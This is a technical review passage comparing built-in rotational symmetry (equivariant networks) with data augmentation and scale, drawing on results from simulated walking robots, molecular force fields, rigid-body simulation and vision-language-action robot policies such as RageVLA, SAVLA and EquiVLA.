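Enlarging a network does not make up for a lack of rotated copies in the training data. *Certified World Models* (2026) reports an experiment that enlarged an ordinary network 88-fold while keeping the same narrow range of training orientations. The largest version was more accurate than a much smaller equivariant network inside that range, but its error outside the range was still 10 to 155 times the equivariant network's. Training on rotated copies that covered the full circle closed the gap.

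A program can also make an ordinary network exactly symmetric at inference time. It runs the network on every rotated copy of the input, much as the encoder in *Equivariant MuZero* did with mazes, then rotates each output back and averages the results. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested this on a task with a single invariant output. Training on rotated copies never reached the target accuracy by itself, but with averaging added, it matched the equivariant network. Averaging requires one run of the network for every rotation in the group.

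### Walkers trained in one direction

*Goal-Conditioned Batch Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Invariant Locomotion* (Mavalankar, 2020) made an early comparison using three simulated robots that had learned to walk in one direction. Mavalankar labelled each recorded step with the position it led to, then trained a goal-conditioned policy to copy the actions. To make a rotated copy of a recording, Mavalankar turned the robot's starting pose by a random angle and replayed the same joint commands in the simulator.

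Another version added an encoder and penalized it for giving a state-goal pair and its rotated copy different codes. The penalty encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it, so this version falls between augmentation and built-in symmetry.

In the test, each robot faced a random direction, with its target within 45° of straight ahead. The Ant's and Humanoid's targets were about 2 to 5 units away, and the Minitaur's about 1.5 to 2.5. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each robot's closest distance to its target.

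| Training | Ant (four legs) | Humanoid | Minitaur (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with goals from the start | 2.608 ± 0.607 | 2.160 ± 0.955 | 1.358 ± 0.326 |
| Copying the original one-direction data | 2.155 ± 1.054 | 2.777 ± 0.841 | 1.403 ± 0.438 |
| Adding rotated copies | 1.721 ± 0.978 | 1.936 ± 0.977 | 1.212 ± 0.485 |
| Rotated copies that must share a code | 1.105 ± 0.866 | 1.779 ± 0.986 | 0.904 ± 0.482 |

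All the methods used the same total number of simulated steps, so the rotated copies helped by adding variety rather than quantity. The shared code helped further on every robot, though only slightly on the Humanoid. But the results vary widely, and the typical result is poor. If the targets were evenly spread, an Ant that never moved would score about 3.5, so even the best version covered only about two-thirds of the distance to the target on average.

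Rotation cannot account for all of this success. Turning the robot and its goal together never changes a goal straight ahead into one 45° to the side, so any skill at turning must have come from sideways movements in the original data. Measuring the goal and the body's motion relative to the direction the robot faces would be a simpler way to get exact invariance here, because every rotated copy would then give the policy the same input.

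### Equal data and equal compute

These experiments were small, and a common view is that networks can learn symmetries when data and computing power are plentiful. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this by training networks to predict how three to ten rigid objects would move as they fell and collided. They compared an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with one that is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections. Both treated the input as an unordered set, so the ordinary transformer also had permutation symmetry.

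At every training budget tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one. According to a fitted curve, the ordinary network's error is proportional to C^−0.268, where C is the number of operations, so halving its error would take about 13 times as much computation.

However, these counts are theoretical. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Much of the 13-fold advantage could disappear in practice unless someone optimises the software.

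With a fixed training budget, the equivariant network's advantage over the ordinary network was larger when there was less data, but augmentation eliminated it. The ordinary network trained on the small dataset thousands of times, and augmentation applied new random transformations to the examples on each pass. When the dataset was so large that the network used each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still performed better.

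Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, then fitted the error to C^−γ, where C is the amount of computation. A larger γ means that extra computation reduces the error more.

| Network | γ | Fall in error from ten times the compute |
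|---|---|---|
| No rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 33% |
| Invariant, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| Equivariant, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 60% |

The gap also widened when training time was measured on identical hardware, which answers the objection about theoretical counts for this task. Augmentation prevented overfitting when 1% of the data was reused 100 times, but left γ at about 0.14. A training penalty for breaking the symmetry also left γ unchanged, and made each training step require about six times as much compute.

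Symmetry may not explain the whole difference, because the networks differ in other ways. For example, the one that uses distances and angles processes four atoms at once. Still, within the most detailed design, adding higher-order geometric features increased γ.

The advantage of equivariant networks can disappear as networks get larger. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), a study of fluid flow, an equivariant network was more accurate than an ordinary one of the same size only up to about 600,000 parameters.

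The two larger studies drew their test examples from the same distribution as their training examples. They are good evidence that symmetry makes learning more efficient, but they do not measure success on goals outside the training range. A non-equivariant network could match an equivariant one on these tests and still fail when a target moved outside that range.

### Large robot models with objects moved

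Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many start from networks pretrained on large collections of images and text, so they can test whether broad training can replace built-in symmetry. Developers often evaluate them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks whose test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered versions of those scenes. Models that had succeeded in more than 90% of the standard tests did far worse when objects changed places. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, two widely used models, fell to zero. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for where the bottle usually stood.

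A milder test gave much higher scores. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted both added clutter and moved targets as layout changes, and π0 succeeded in about 70% of these trials. Several models performed well with added clutter but much worse when the target moved, so a high layout score can hide failure on new positions.

Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA on more than 20,000 varied trajectories. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera views, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% with changed layouts and from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose for the arm. Newer models score higher overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5 on this benchmark, but the paper's own model still lost 21 percentage points when the layout changed.

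The best case for varied data comes from Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*. They divided each demonstration into stages, such as grasping and placing, and attached each stage to the object it acts on. If O is the object's original pose, O′ its new pose and H the hand's recorded pose, the new hand pose is

H′ = O′ O⁻¹ H.

The product O⁻¹H is the hand's pose in the object-centred frame described earlier, and multiplying by O′ converts it back to room coordinates, with the object at its new location. Here the frame is used to create data rather than to describe the policy's input.

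Because each stage has its own object, the program can move the plate without moving the mug, which is impossible when shifting the whole scene. It then ran every new trajectory in the simulator and kept only those that completed the task. This turned 6,500 human demonstrations into 132,610 training trajectories. The policy also received a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate vision network extracted from the camera image.

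Singh and Kanjilal compared this policy with π0.5, trained on the original demonstrations, by moving the object that the robot had to pick up. The table shows success rates over 200 trials for each distance along the two axes of the tabletop.

| Distance moved | RageVLA, x-axis | π0.5, x-axis | RageVLA, y-axis | π0.5, y-axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 98.0% | 91.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| 14 cm | 88.0% | 59.5% | 94.0% | 61.0% |
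| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% | 83.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% | 49.5% | 7.0% |
| 35 cm | 44.5% | 0% | 26.0% | 0% |

At 35 cm, half the trials were impossible, for example because the object was out of reach. RageVLA succeeded in 83% of the remaining trials along the x-axis and 52% along the y-axis.

These positions were outside the training range for π0.5, but most were inside it for RageVLA, because the program had placed objects all over the reachable part of the table. The augmentation worked by extending the range, and the experiment doesn't show what the policy would do beyond the new limits.

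The comparison between RageVLA and π0.5 also cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the object list, since RageVLA had both and π0.5 had neither. The list clearly mattered, because success in the original scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5% when the researchers gave each object another object's position but left the images unchanged. The form of the input may matter as much as the variety of the data, since more varied table heights barely helped the policy in the section on relative encodings that still received the hand's absolute pose.

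Training on varied data also failed to solve some position tests. When objects swapped places, RageVLA's success rates on four groups of tasks were 94%, 53%, 51% and 36%. π0.5 did slightly better on the last group, with 38%. All the RageVLA results come from simulation and a single training run.

Singh and Kanjilal report that ASPIRE, a quite different system, succeeds even more often when objects are moved. In ASPIRE, a language model writes and debugs a program for each task, using tools that locate objects and plan movements. The program can calculate its movements from measured positions, so it doesn't have to learn how movements depend on location. With the most successful language models, writing the program took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task.

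### Adding symmetry to large robot models

Many recent robot policies generate movements by diffusion, which refines random numbers in several steps into a sequence of actions. In *Equivariant Diffusion Policy* (2024), Wang, Hart and colleagues built rotation symmetry into the refinement. If the random numbers favour no direction and every step is equivariant, rotating the scene rotates the distribution of movements. The random start can also break ties between equally good movements, such as passing a pillar on the left or the right.

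*SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that built-in symmetry brought substantial gains when demonstrations were scarce. It is harder to apply to a vision-language-action model, because rebuilding a network with billions of trained weights from symmetric layers is impractical. Two systems from 2026 avoid this by starting from GR00T N1.5, leaving its vision and language network unchanged, and replacing the part that generates actions with an equivariant one.

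*EquiVLA* passes eight rotated copies of each image through the vision network and combines the results. It also uses a new action network. Together, these changes raised average success on the standard LIBERO tasks from 78.1% to 92.6%. With the new action network but not the rotated images, average success was 91.0%.

SAVLA uses a small extra network to estimate how far the scene has turned, then warps the image back to its usual orientation. Li and colleagues compared it directly with augmentation. They simulated rotating the scene by moving the camera around the table and converting the robot's coordinates to match, so the arm made the same physical movements at every angle and its joint limits could not break the symmetry. They trained the augmented models on angles up to 30° in either direction, for as long as the plain model.

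| Model | Rotations up to 30° | Rotations of 35° and 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.5% | 1.9% |
| With warped copies of the images | 69.1% | 24.0% |
| With newly rendered images | 74.5% | 59.2% |
| SAVLA | 90.4% | 64.5% |

Built-in symmetry did best, but its lead over newly rendered images shrank from 16 points to 5 outside the range of the copies, where it should have been largest. The likely reason is that SAVLA as a whole is only approximately symmetric, because its warp treats the scene as a flat tabletop, which becomes less accurate as the angle grows. When the researchers replaced the warped image with the true image from the usual viewpoint, success was about 97% even at 25° and 30°. The augmented models might also have improved with longer training, since they had more variety to learn in the same number of steps.

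Results from the two systems conflict on whether more demonstrations make symmetry less useful. SAVLA's lead on the standard tasks fell from 8.8 points with a tenth of the data to 5.1 with all of it, while EquiVLA's rose from 1.8 points to 14.5. The teams prepared the plain model differently, and it reached 86.5% in one study and 78.1% in the other. The EquiVLA team also trained for fewer steps on the smaller datasets. With only two studies and these differences, the trend remains uncertain.

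### Cost and ease of use

Built-in symmetry has serious practical drawbacks. *EquiVLA* takes 194 milliseconds to choose its movements, compared with 64 for the plain model, so it can update them about 5 times a second instead of 15. Training on LIBERO took 17 hours instead of 5. Its action network also had to be trained from scratch, because the plain model's trained weights do not fit the symmetric layers. Augmentation does not change the network, so decisions take no longer and every trained weight can be reused.

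*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that symmetric networks also take more effort to build and debug, and that developers' time is often scarcer in industry than computing power. It connects the issue to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods with more computation eventually overtake methods with built-in human knowledge. The developers of AlphaFold 3, a leading model of protein structure, chose augmentation over equivariance. According to *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study in particle physics, building in a symmetry is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than the same amount of computation would if used to train a less demanding network on more data.

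By that standard, the evidence from molecules favours built-in symmetry, and so does the evidence from colliding objects if software can make the equivariant network run efficiently. Neither result settles the question for robots, where a policy that reacts slowly may fail even if its predictions are accurate.

Augmentation still requires the designer to know the symmetry, because training on a wrong copy teaches the model a wrong action. Good copies can also be hard to produce. In the SAVLA comparison, warping the existing images was easier than rendering new ones but did far worse at large angles. Singh and Kanjilal could move objects freely and discard every failed trajectory because they had a simulator, which also supplied the labels for training their vision network.

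A designer usually can't check the copies this way when the recordings come from a real robot, which makes built-in symmetry more attractive. On real robots, *EquiVLA* raised average success over five tasks from 54% to 72%, though it made no difference on folding shorts, where the direction hardly varied. SAVLA raised average success over three tasks from 61.7% to 71.7%. When Li and colleagues repeated their rotation test on a real arm, at angles up to 30°, the plain model averaged 47.9% and SAVLA 57.1%, a much smaller lead than in simulation.
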